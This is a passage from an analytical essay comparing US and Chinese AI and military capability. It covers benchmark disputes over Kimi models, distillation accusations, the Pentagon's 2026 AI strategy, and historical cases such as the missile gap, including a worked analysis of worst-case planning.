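These results are strong evidence that K3 had not caught up in everything, but they cover only one field. K3's overall hacking score came from the exploit benchmark alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited what the testers could run. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had included a route for the attacker to find. CAISI and AISI do not appear to have published a fuller test of K3, so there is no official figure to compare with V4 Pro's eight months.

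The best available figures for Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, come from Moonshot and private companies. Moonshot made the model by training K3 further and released it in late October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world and said its release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

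By December the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was again 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article gives K3.1 Pro a score of about 46 or 47, whereas the older K3 had scored 57 in July. Moonshot's newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse, so Artificial Analysis had probably made its index harder. Scores from different months are comparable only if the test has stayed the same. Another index cited by EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind an American model.

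Hacking tests may also be a weaker measure of K3.1 Pro's general ability than they were of K3's. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the parameters. A low score could therefore reflect that decision rather than the limits of Moonshot's engineers.

### Objections to the government tests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also describes CAISI's work as part of an effort to secure American leadership.

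But CAISI has published findings that do not suit that message. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but in May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which makes a fault in its test set-up less likely.

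Private questions make cheating harder, but they also stop outsiders from checking for mistakes or bias. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and when it released the V4 results, it had not yet published the full description it had promised. V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation runs, and this partly eases the concern.

Testers may not elicit an unfamiliar model's best results. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for special ways to improve their performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

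Equal computing limits can also put cheap models at a disadvantage. AISI allowed every model the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts would not help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step, but they could help a lot if it occasionally succeeded.

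Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a much smaller gap of 2.7 points between the best American and Chinese models. This is consistent with a lag of several months, because the length of the lag depends on how quickly scores on a test are rising. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests but were far apart on PortBench.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

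In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Fable. Jacob Helberg, who was now an under secretary of state and had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, called it a "heist". AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

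Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Anthropic had released Fable to the public on 1 July. The short interval is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone. But The Straits Times reported that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3 appeared, so some users may have had access before 1 July. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, or used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training.

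Moonshot attributes K3's improvement mainly to new design and training methods. A company cannot copy a model's internal design from its answers, so distillation does not explain those changes, though a company could still train a model of its own design partly on a rival's outputs. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not think K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". His opinion carries more weight than the same statement from Moonshot because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has condemned distillation.

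The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. Distillation could explain the results because public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, leaving a distiller with few good examples. But Moonshot may equally have given hacking little attention. Neither CAISI nor AISI drew a conclusion about distillation from the results.

After K3's release, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and Chinese companies released no comparable flagship model for about two months. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress depended on copying. 佘 presents K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model despite the new defences. But two months is a short pause, and K3.1 Pro still benefited from whatever had gone into K3.

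Distillation matters more for forecasts than for measurements of present ability. If K3 can do a task, how Moonshot trained it does not change that. But if Chinese companies need answers from American models to improve, they may find it hard to take the lead, and better defences against distillation could slow them down. Anthropic's count of accounts and exchanges is evidence that the companies tried to learn from Claude, but it does not show how much their models improved as a result.

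### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public models may be a poor guide to what either country's laboratories can do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. CAISI, which had access, found that it scored 80% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GLM-5.2. Comparing only the models that anyone could use in the spring of 2026 would therefore have understated the American lead.

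Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. If so, tests of open-weight models will increasingly underestimate China's AI capability. Government testers can measure a private model if its developer cooperates, but CAISI is much more likely to get that cooperation from American companies.

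### Anthropic and Ding on what a lead is worth

In the same paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates were uncertain. It argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it enforced its limits on chip exports and stopped distillation. It warned that China could otherwise stay only a few months behind, or even overtake the United States.

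Anthropic's case rests mainly on computing power. It cites an analysis that China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, using foreign data centres and distilling American models. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Such cases are good evidence that Chinese companies want more American chips, but they do not show how large the gap would be without those chips. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

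Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 index had put China's AI potential at about half of America's, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic exaggerates how quickly a better model changes a country's power. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy new military abilities in "weeks, not years". Ding answers that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

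Ding cites three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding argues that if a small team at a leading AI company had to make these adjustments, a whole economy or army will take much longer to adapt.

Anthropic's counterexample is that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Software companies are unusually well placed to use AI, so this is weak evidence about factories or armies. But Ding's historical cases are also an imperfect guide, because electricity, unlike AI, could not write software or help people work out how to use it. Ding acknowledges that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development.

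Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will have its main effects. If AI transforms the world by 2028, a lead of one or two years could be extremely valuable, and China would have little time to replace the chips it could not buy. If the main effects take ten years or more, the lead matters less, and export controls might push China to build a chip industry that the United States could no longer restrict. Ding adds that the two countries' AI industries are connected. The American company Perplexity, for instance, has offered its subscribers both Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship.

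## Military AI in China and the United States

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it on tasks that Moonshot did not choose. But nobody outside the Chinese military can test the software in its drones and command posts this way, and Chinese analysts cannot test the American equivalents. Each side therefore has to judge the other by its parades, exercises, procurement notices, patents and published doctrine on how to fight.

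### Why military AI is hard to judge

A weapon in a parade may be a finished product or a mock-up. Exercises are better evidence, but officers usually choose the place, the weather and the opponent. A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted an AI system and had money for it, but the supplier may deliver it late or soldiers may stop using it. Armed forces also keep some purchases secret, so the notices may leave out the best systems. Patents and doctrine are weaker evidence still, because inventors can patent devices that nobody builds, and officers can write doctrine for operations their forces can't yet carry out.

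Outsiders rarely learn how often a system fails. Suppose a swarm of drones works 80% of the time. Three demonstrations in a row will all succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so an army could easily put on a perfect show with drones that fail one time in five. It takes far more trials to establish that a system is reliable. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be:

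0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 95% needs 59 trials without a failure. Twenty perfect trials, the minimum Convair thought a missile needed in the 1950s, would show with the same confidence only that the rate is above about 86%.

This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but in war the enemy tries to change them. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) notes that as remotely operated and autonomous weapons have spread in Ukraine, both sides have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. A drone that finds its targets at first may therefore miss them a few months later.

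Software is also harder to count than missiles. Satellites could show American analysts each new Soviet silo, but two drones that look identical from above may run very different programs. An update could improve a whole fleet in a day or introduce a fault into every drone.

### What American officials say about China

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it aims to replace the United States as the world leader in the field by 2030. They wrote that China has many skilled people, extensive data, government money and growing partnerships abroad, and that it is spreading the use of AI "at scale" at home and in other countries.

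These statements are about China's intentions, resources and use of AI in general. The assessment's AI section gives no example of an AI system the Chinese military has fielded. It notes that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, but doesn't name the armies that used it. It also says AI could help with weapons design, hacking and making uncrewed vehicles more independent.

The agencies are much more precise about things they can count. They project that missiles able to strike the United States will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they report that Russia's Arctic fleet has 42 icebreakers. The AI section contains no comparable figure, and it is not obvious what the agencies would count. They may also know more than they published, since they offer policymakers more in classified briefings. The lack of examples is therefore poor evidence that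 China has fielded little military AI.

In its December 2025 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon told Congress that China had been catching up in generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content), according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). That fits the measurements of Chinese commercial models. The Chinese military can presumably use any open-weight model that a Chinese company releases, so those measurements are reasonable evidence of how capable the models available to it are. But they are weak evidence of what it has put into weapons or headquarters, because using a model there also requires secure computers, suitable data and people who know when to distrust it.

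In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Jacob Stokes (2024) wrote that China sees AI playing a central role in advancing its military power. He then discussed separately what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had done with AI so far and the obstacles that could keep it from reaching its goals.

### The case that China is ahead or adopts faster

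Some American officers think the usual mistake is to underestimate China. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, told The Washington Times in November 2021 that Chinese military capabilities kept exceeding American estimates. He thought no other country in recent history had done so as consistently, not even the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War.

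The comparison with the Soviet Union is doubtful, since the Soviet ICBM force outgrew American forecasts year after year in the 1960s. Hinote also worked for a service that competes for money to counter China. But if he was right about the trend, analysts should be slow to assume that Chinese programmes will fall short. The article's examples include hypersonic and nuclear weapons, which require industrial strength and steady funding. Industrial strength and funding would also help China build large numbers of cheap drones, but they are a weaker guide to whether the drones' software works.

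A second argument is that China could be behind in research and still get new AI to its forces first. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government adopts them slowly. He blames old bureaucracy, the budget system and relations between Congress and the executive. He suggests that China may "get there later, but adopt the upside faster".

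The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* similarly argues that a lead of a few months in models has almost no military value because adoption takes years. Suppose a Chinese model appears eight months after an equally good American one, and the Pentagon needs 36 months to put a new model into service. The PLA would field its model first if it needed less than 28 months to do so.

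This argument is weakest in assuming that the PLA adopts AI faster. The rapid spread of AI in China's shops, factories and city streets is some evidence that it does, but armed forces have their own rules, rivalries and old equipment. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has had few chances to find out which of its systems work in combat. Horowitz offered his view as a worry about what might happen.

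### Shanahan's warning

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, has unusual experience of how hard it is for a military to adopt AI. He set up and led Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to use AI in military intelligence, and then the department's Joint AI Center. In December 2023 he took part in a Senate forum on AI and national security. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, warned that exaggerated claims about AI and uncertainty about other countries' progress were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". He wrote that American and Chinese leaders were each sure their rival was developing military AI quickly, and he feared that both would rush to deploy systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe".

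In Shanahan's account, China and the United States may be overestimating each other's military AI, and each could take the other's hurried response as proof that its estimate was right. The Americans made a similar mistake during the missile gap of the late 1950s, when they badly overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs, but Khrushchev knew how few he had.

Shanahan rejected the idea that the United States had already lost the AI race. He wrote that, in his experience, the PLA had much the same trouble as the Pentagon in getting beyond small projects. He described the American problem in detail: government departments were built to buy hardware, the Pentagon's computer systems and data were in poor order, and engineers often attached AI to old weapons as an afterthought. He gave no such detail about the PLA, so the comparison rests on his informed judgment.

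He also wanted the Pentagon to move faster. He asked Congress for substantially more money for AI, called aversion to risk a path to irrelevance, and wrote that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". His warning about exaggeration is more persuasive because a frightening picture of China would have helped his case for funding.

To get better estimates, Shanahan proposed that the intelligence agencies keep an up-to-date comparison of the United States, China and Russia. It would cover funding, every layer of the technology, how Chinese and Russian forces were reorganising to use AI, and what new ways of fighting they had developed. He also wanted American and Chinese officials to discuss military AI directly, joined by people who had worked on it. Talks could correct some mistakes, although each side would have reasons to hide its weaknesses and its best systems.

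### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. If he meant it that way, he was telling the armed forces to accept AI that might not do what they want. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices and policies, and Hegseth used it that way twice elsewhere in the memo. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* gives some support to this milder reading. In that speech, three days after the memo, he made the same comparison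 right after complaining about committees that take months or years.

Hegseth's instructions on testing are clearer. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must remove, along with rules on sharing data, contracts, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In the speech, he said "We are blowing up these barriers" and that barriers in these areas, including testing, now counted as operational risks.

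Under the memo, officials can more easily set aside the department's own rules, and those who want to keep a test must do more to justify it. Hegseth told the audience that anyone who wanted to block progress could "work somewhere else". The memo did not abolish any particular test, and tests that Congress requires remain. The board may use its power often or hardly at all.

He also changed what the department measures. The memo requires statistics on how quickly AI reaches users, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, and future funding is to depend mainly on use and effect. It also requires a benchmark for "model objectivity", which covers truthful answers and the absence of what Hegseth called ideological tuning. It does not require similar statistics on accidents or wrongly identified targets. The armed forces must have new commercial models within 30 days of their public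 release. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that a company's usage policy cannot rule out lawful military work.

The 30-day target is a response to the complaint that the United States adopts AI too slowly. If the Pentagon met it, and Chinese models came out eight months after equally good American ones, the PLA would be seven months behind even if it adopted each model on release day. But replacing models often makes their reliability harder to establish. Fifty-nine successful trials of one model are much weaker evidence about its successor, so testers would have to repeat many of them after each update.

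Hegseth wants to do more of the testing while AI systems are in use. Soldiers are to try the systems continuously and report problems within days, and he promised mock battles every quarter. This can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. Shanahan recommended a similar approach in 2023, with simple early versions and constant contact between developers, testers and users. But he thought formal testing mattered at least as much for AI as for other weapons, and perhaps more while the technology was young. He saw no contradiction between testing and speed. Two months after Hegseth's memo, the intelligence agencies similarly wrote that military uses of AI carry risks that need careful engineering before wide deployment.

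The strategy is poor evidence that overestimating China made the Pentagon less careful. Hegseth did not name China in the memo or the speech. He referred to "adversaries" in both, and in the speech also to "authoritarian regimes" that could copy American inventions and distil American AI models. He claimed that the United States was ahead and ordered the department to build on "its lead over our adversaries", so the Pentagon may have been hurrying to protect a lead rather than to close a gap.

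Hegseth implied that rivals were moving quickly, telling the audience that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". He gave no figures for what any of them had fielded, although a classified annex to the memo may contain some. Many of his complaints were unrelated to foreign AI, such as those about late and expensive weapons, a defence industry with too few companies, and councils that never decided anything. Hegseth had his own reasons for wanting the changes, as did Robert Kahn, who cited Japan when he asked for computing money in 1982.

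### How American programmes look from China

The January strategy is a move that Chinese analysts can see. It announces seven projects, including "Agent Network", which would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks, and "Open Arsenal", which would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". An analyst who took these as descriptions of what American forces could already do would make the same mistake as Americans who read China's 2017 plan as proof of what China could already do. The first demonstrations were due within six months. Project leaders also had to report their speed every month, which gave them a reason to choose demonstrations they could finish on time.

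The war with Iran in early 2026 provided much better evidence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace of operations was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, so this was repeated, large-scale use rather than a rehearsed demonstration.

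A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That figure is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct or how carefully people checked them. The Pentagon had been working on Maven since 2017, and Iran was a much weaker opponent than China would be. Chinese forces could do more to jam communications, deceive sensors and attack the computers the system depends on. A Chinese analyst should therefore conclude that the United States can use AI to plan a large air campaign, but be less sure how well the system would work in a war with China.

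It is harder to tell whether Chinese leaders overestimate American military AI. Shanahan wrote that they believed the United States was developing it rapidly, but he quoted no Chinese official. That belief was also correct, since the Pentagon was trying to do so. Chinese leaders would have overestimated American military AI only if they thought its systems were more numerous or more reliable than they were.

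The intelligence agencies also think Chinese officials probably worry that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would make Washington more willing to attack China in a crisis. They say this worry is likely driving China to focus on the shield's space-based parts in arms-control talks. If so, Chinese officials are responding to a system that the United States has not finished building. That may be reasonable, because China would also need years to prepare for it. But this is an American judgment about Chinese thinking, and it does not concern AI.

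Chinese analysts could underestimate American military AI if they believed everything American officials say about their own failings. In January 2026 Hegseth compared the Pentagon's past efforts to a science fair, and within about two months American forces were using AI to pick targets in Iran. Officials who want money or reform have good reason to emphasize obstacles. American analysts need the same caution when Chinese officers write about the PLA's difficulties with AI.

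## What the cases have in common and what corrected them

In each of the first eight cases below, at least some well-placed observers overestimated a rival. The last row shows an underestimate for comparison. The table omits military AI because outsiders do not yet know how capable either side's systems are. The final count of heavy bombers comes from Garthoff.

| Case | Visible move | Inference | True capability | Who stood to gain from a high estimate | What corrected it, and how long that took |
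|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Uranium embargo, 1939 | Germany might be two years ahead | Small reactor project, no bomb industry | Nobody obvious at first | Captured papers, five years |
| Bomber gap | Moscow air display, 1955 | 500 to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | US Air Force | Tail numbers and photographs of factories, three years |
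| Missile gap | ICBM test and Sputnik, 1957 | 500 ICBMs by about 1961 | Four launchers in mid-1961 | US Air Force, missile makers, Democratic candidates, Khrushchev | Satellite photographs, four years |
| Soviet cybernetics | Party programme, 1961 | Computer-run factories by 1970 | Computer centres with no network | Soviet enthusiasts, the CIA's cybernetics branch | Expert panel, two years |
| Fifth Generation | Japanese plan, 1981 | Japan would lead in AI | Fast parallel machines that few companies wanted | DARPA, researchers, expert-system companies | The project's results, more than ten years |
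| Chinese AI | National plan, 2017; Wu Dao 2.0, 2021 | A peer that might lead within a decade | Language models two or three years behind in 2023 | AI companies and defence contractors | Weak chatbots, two years after Wu Dao |
| DeepSeek R1 | Release, January 2025 | Nearly level, at a tiny fraction of the cost | Strong on exams, weaker on long practical tasks | DeepSeek, American companies seeking government help | Government tests, eight months |
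| Kimi K3 | Release, July 2026 | American lead almost gone | Well behind in hacking, no official overall figure | Moonshot, Americans who wanted tighter controls | Government hacking tests, one week |
| Soviet ICBM build-up (underestimated) | New silos, 1960s | 400 to 700 launchers by 1970 | 1,371 launchers | US Air Force | More silos, year by year |

The overestimates took anywhere from a week to more than ten years to correct. The quickest to be corrected was that of Kimi K3, which outsiders could test directly. The Fifth Generation took the longest because nobody could inspect its machines until the researchers had built them.

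### Prepared successes, bluffs, sponsors and secrets

In about half of the cases, observers mistook a prepared success for general ability, much as people did in the experiments on early success and quiz questioners. The Soviet Union may have flown every Bison it had in 1955, and its ICBM test followed a decade of work on rockets. Wu Dao's parameter count and R1's exam results also made their developers look stronger than they were. This pattern doesn't fit the German embargo, which was not a success, or the alarms of 1961 and 1981, which were largely about plans.

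Even where preparation mattered, it left a lot to interpretation. The Soviets stopped testing their ICBM for a long period in 1958 and 1959. According to Garthoff, Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought its designers had run into problems. The second group was right, but the agencies did not confidently accept this until 1961.

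Deliberate bluffing explains only the missile gap well. Rivals usually have an incentive to exaggerate, and according to the Arms Control Association's account, this source of bias is so obvious that people often overlook it. But Khrushchev announced mass production of ICBMs in February 1959, 14 months after American agencies had first predicted 500 of them, so he helped to prolong the mistake but did not start it. The Soviet cyberneticists were trying to persuade their own government, and DeepSeek stated plainly what its $5.6 million figure left out.

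Khrushchev also told the truth about some things. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a review of the evidence. The CIA made each military service justify its part of the estimate in detail, and in many cases the services could not. By May all the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". An analyst who discounted everything Khrushchev said, as his missile claims deserved, would have rejected an accurate figure for the size of his forces.

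The prospect of budgets and contracts doesn't by itself explain the overestimates. Somebody stood to gain from a high estimate in almost every case, but such people are nearly always present, including when estimates are accurate or too low. The Air Force wanted more missiles throughout the 1960s, but even its forecasts of the Soviet force in 1970 were far too low. The Army and Navy had an interest in low figures during the missile gap, and their estimates happened to be closer to the truth. In 1939 the physicists who feared a German bomb had no large programme to protect.

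Sponsors probably do more to decide which estimate becomes famous than to create it. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers, and Kahn cited Japan to justify research he already wanted to fund. The problem is more direct when the sponsor also supplies the estimate. According to the Arms Control Association's account, the US government often hires companies to assess foreign missile defences when those same companies could later win contracts to overcome them.

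Undue trust in secret information fits the case of the RAND analysts but not several others. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, later wrote that his security clearances had misled him, because secret estimates convinced him and his colleagues that the danger was urgent. Einstein and Szilard had no secret intelligence about a German bomb, and the alarms about Soviet cybernetics, Japanese computers and Chinese AI drew mostly on published material.

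Secrecy did more to delay the correction of mistakes than to help it. RAND did not know how far the services disagreed, Eisenhower would not reveal the spy flights that reassured him, and Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. But photographs of the Soviet Union from secret satellites ended the belief in a missile gap.

### Planning for the worst

American intelligence analysts openly defended their habit of planning for the worst. Garthoff writes that they leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". Between 1946 and 1952 they repeatedly described what Soviet forces could do in an attack one and a half to two years away, and they kept moving the date later as time passed.

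This can be a rational way to plan. Suppose a government must prepare for some number of enemy missiles. Each missile it fails to prepare for costs 9 units, and each one it prepares for that never appears costs 1 unit. Let F be the probability that the true number is no higher than the planned one. Preparing for one more missile saves 9 units if the true number is higher, which has probability 1 − F, and wastes 1 unit if it is not. The government should keep raising its plan until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

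9 × (1 − F) = 1 × F, so F = 9/10 = 90%

It should therefore plan for the 90th percentile, the level that the true number has only a 10% chance of exceeding.

Now suppose that hurrying causes accidents, so that each unnecessary unit of preparation costs 3 units instead of 1:

9 × (1 − F) = 3 × F, so F = 9/12 = 75%

The right level falls to the 75th percentile, even though underestimating does three times as much harm as overestimating. The size of the change depends on how uncertain the government is. If analysts see a 50% chance of at most 100 missiles, a 75% chance of at most 200 and a 90% chance of at most 400, accounting for accidents halves the plan from 400 to 200. If the three figures were 100, 110 and 120, it would lower the plan only from 120 to 110.

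The calculation assumes that the plan does not affect the rival. Garthoff says American estimates almost never allowed that the Soviet Union might be partly reacting to the United States. If a government prepares for 400 missiles and the rival responds by building more, the original percentiles are out of date. Comparing preparation to insurance leaves out this risk, because buying fire insurance does not make fires more likely.

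A cautious plan is also different from a biased estimate. In the example, an honest analyst reports a middle estimate of 100 and says 400 is possible, and the government chooses to prepare for 400. But if the analyst reports 400 as the most likely number, a government that doesn't know about the adjustment may add its own margin. If it multiplied by four again, it would prepare for 1,600.

In a 1983 report on hazardous chemicals, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, similarly distinguished estimating risks from deciding which ones to take. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses that report to argue that the people who estimate an AI project's risks should not also decide which ones to take. The council itself did not recommend separating the staff completely, because it feared they would stop talking to each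 other.

American intelligence never settled the question so clearly. Garthoff writes that nobody directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, so analysts sometimes made the choice themselves by hedging. The 1999 National Intelligence Estimate on foreign missiles did separate the two but gave the worst case more prominence. According to the Arms Control Association, it contained both "most likely" and "could" projections, and listed near the top of its findings that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade. Iran did not test an ICBM in that period.

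A record of past forecasts can help distinguish caution from bias. Cautious but honest analysts give wide ranges that usually contain the truth. The truth exceeds their 90th percentile about one time in ten. Caution alone cannot explain the missile-gap forecasts, since even the low ends of their ranges were far above the real number of launchers. In the forecasts Wohlstetter reviewed from the following decade, the high figures were too low to be prudent upper limits, because the Soviet force usually exceeded them.

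### Whether the famous cases are typical

Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, draws three lessons for scientists from the Manhattan Project and the missile gap. They should confirm that a rival is racing before they support a crash programme, be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and not give up their influence too easily. He thinks their influence is considerable because a crash programme needs their advocacy and their work.

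Belfield wants scientists to be highly confident about the rival before they join a race. The harms assumed in the calculation above would not justify such a strict standard. If missing a real race has a harm of 9 and joining a false one has a harm of 1, joining is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real race exceeds 10%. If the harms are 9 and 3, the threshold is 25%. Requiring 90% confidence makes sense only if joining a false race is nine times as bad as missing a real one. Someone who expects a hurried AI project to end in catastrophe could coherently hold that view, but two historical mistakes are not enough to establish it.

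A more basic objection to learning from these cases is that writers choose them because they went wrong, and a list of false alarms is bound to suggest that most alarms are false. Belfield grants that his two cases do not show which mistake is more common, and says he meant them as a warning. The table above has the same weakness.

Less famous estimates give a more balanced picture. Garthoff lists a number of other American errors from the 1950s:

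- The agencies underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending, the number of soldiers in the early 1950s, the medium bomber force and the supply of uranium.
- They overestimated the early stock of nuclear weapons, submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and the number of soldiers in the late 1950s.

That makes four underestimates and five overestimates. He adds that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy, which helps explain why few people remember them. The agencies also got some forecasts right. In March 1963 they predicted that Soviet medium- and intermediate-range launchers would level off at 700 to 750, and the number reached 709. That forecast was easier than most because about 600 launchers already existed and another 75 were under construction.

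To find out whether visible moves cause overestimates, a researcher would need to choose the sample before knowing the outcomes. The researcher might take every dated, numerical forecast that one country's agencies made about a rival over several decades, and compare those made soon after a visible move with those made at quieter times. The sample would also need to include moves that alarmed nobody, because eight false alarms out of ten moves would suggest a serious bias, while eight out of 200 would suggest that observers rarely overreact.

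Repeated forecasts of the same build-up should not count as separate cases. The observers should also come from more than one country, since almost all those in the table are American. Garthoff says the limited Soviet evidence suggests that Moscow considerably exaggerated Western aggressiveness and capabilities. Belfield mentions the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, which grew partly because Soviet leaders assumed the United States was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons, when President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme.

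The existing cases are good evidence that intelligent, well-informed people can badly overestimate a rival after a visible move, but poor evidence of how often that happens. Nobody appears to have assembled a sample of AI cases that could be used to estimate the frequency.

### Counting chips and data centres

Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because missiles need launchers, which analysts could count. Large AI models need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can also partly measure. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that governments study energy use to detect secret training runs, and use remote sensing to find undeclared data centres. Belfield would also watch government spending and look for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

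Such counts are most useful for ruling things out. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's and New York's main AI safety laws treat a model as a frontier model. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and stays 40% busy for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10^21:

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

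The company would therefore need about 32,000 such chips. If an analyst could show that a rival had only 3,000, the analyst could conclude that the rival would need more than two years to train the model. But finding 32,000 chips would not show that the rival had trained the model, or that the model was good.

A country's total AI computing power is a poor guide to its individual companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest runs other services or belongs to companies that do not train leading models, so a country could have many chips and no leading AI developer.

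A company's spending is more informative but can also mislead. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Annualized, the quarterly figure is about 92 times the 2023 total. This money pays for experiments and for running models for customers as well as for training, but an observer might easily infer from it that Anthropic was training enormous models.

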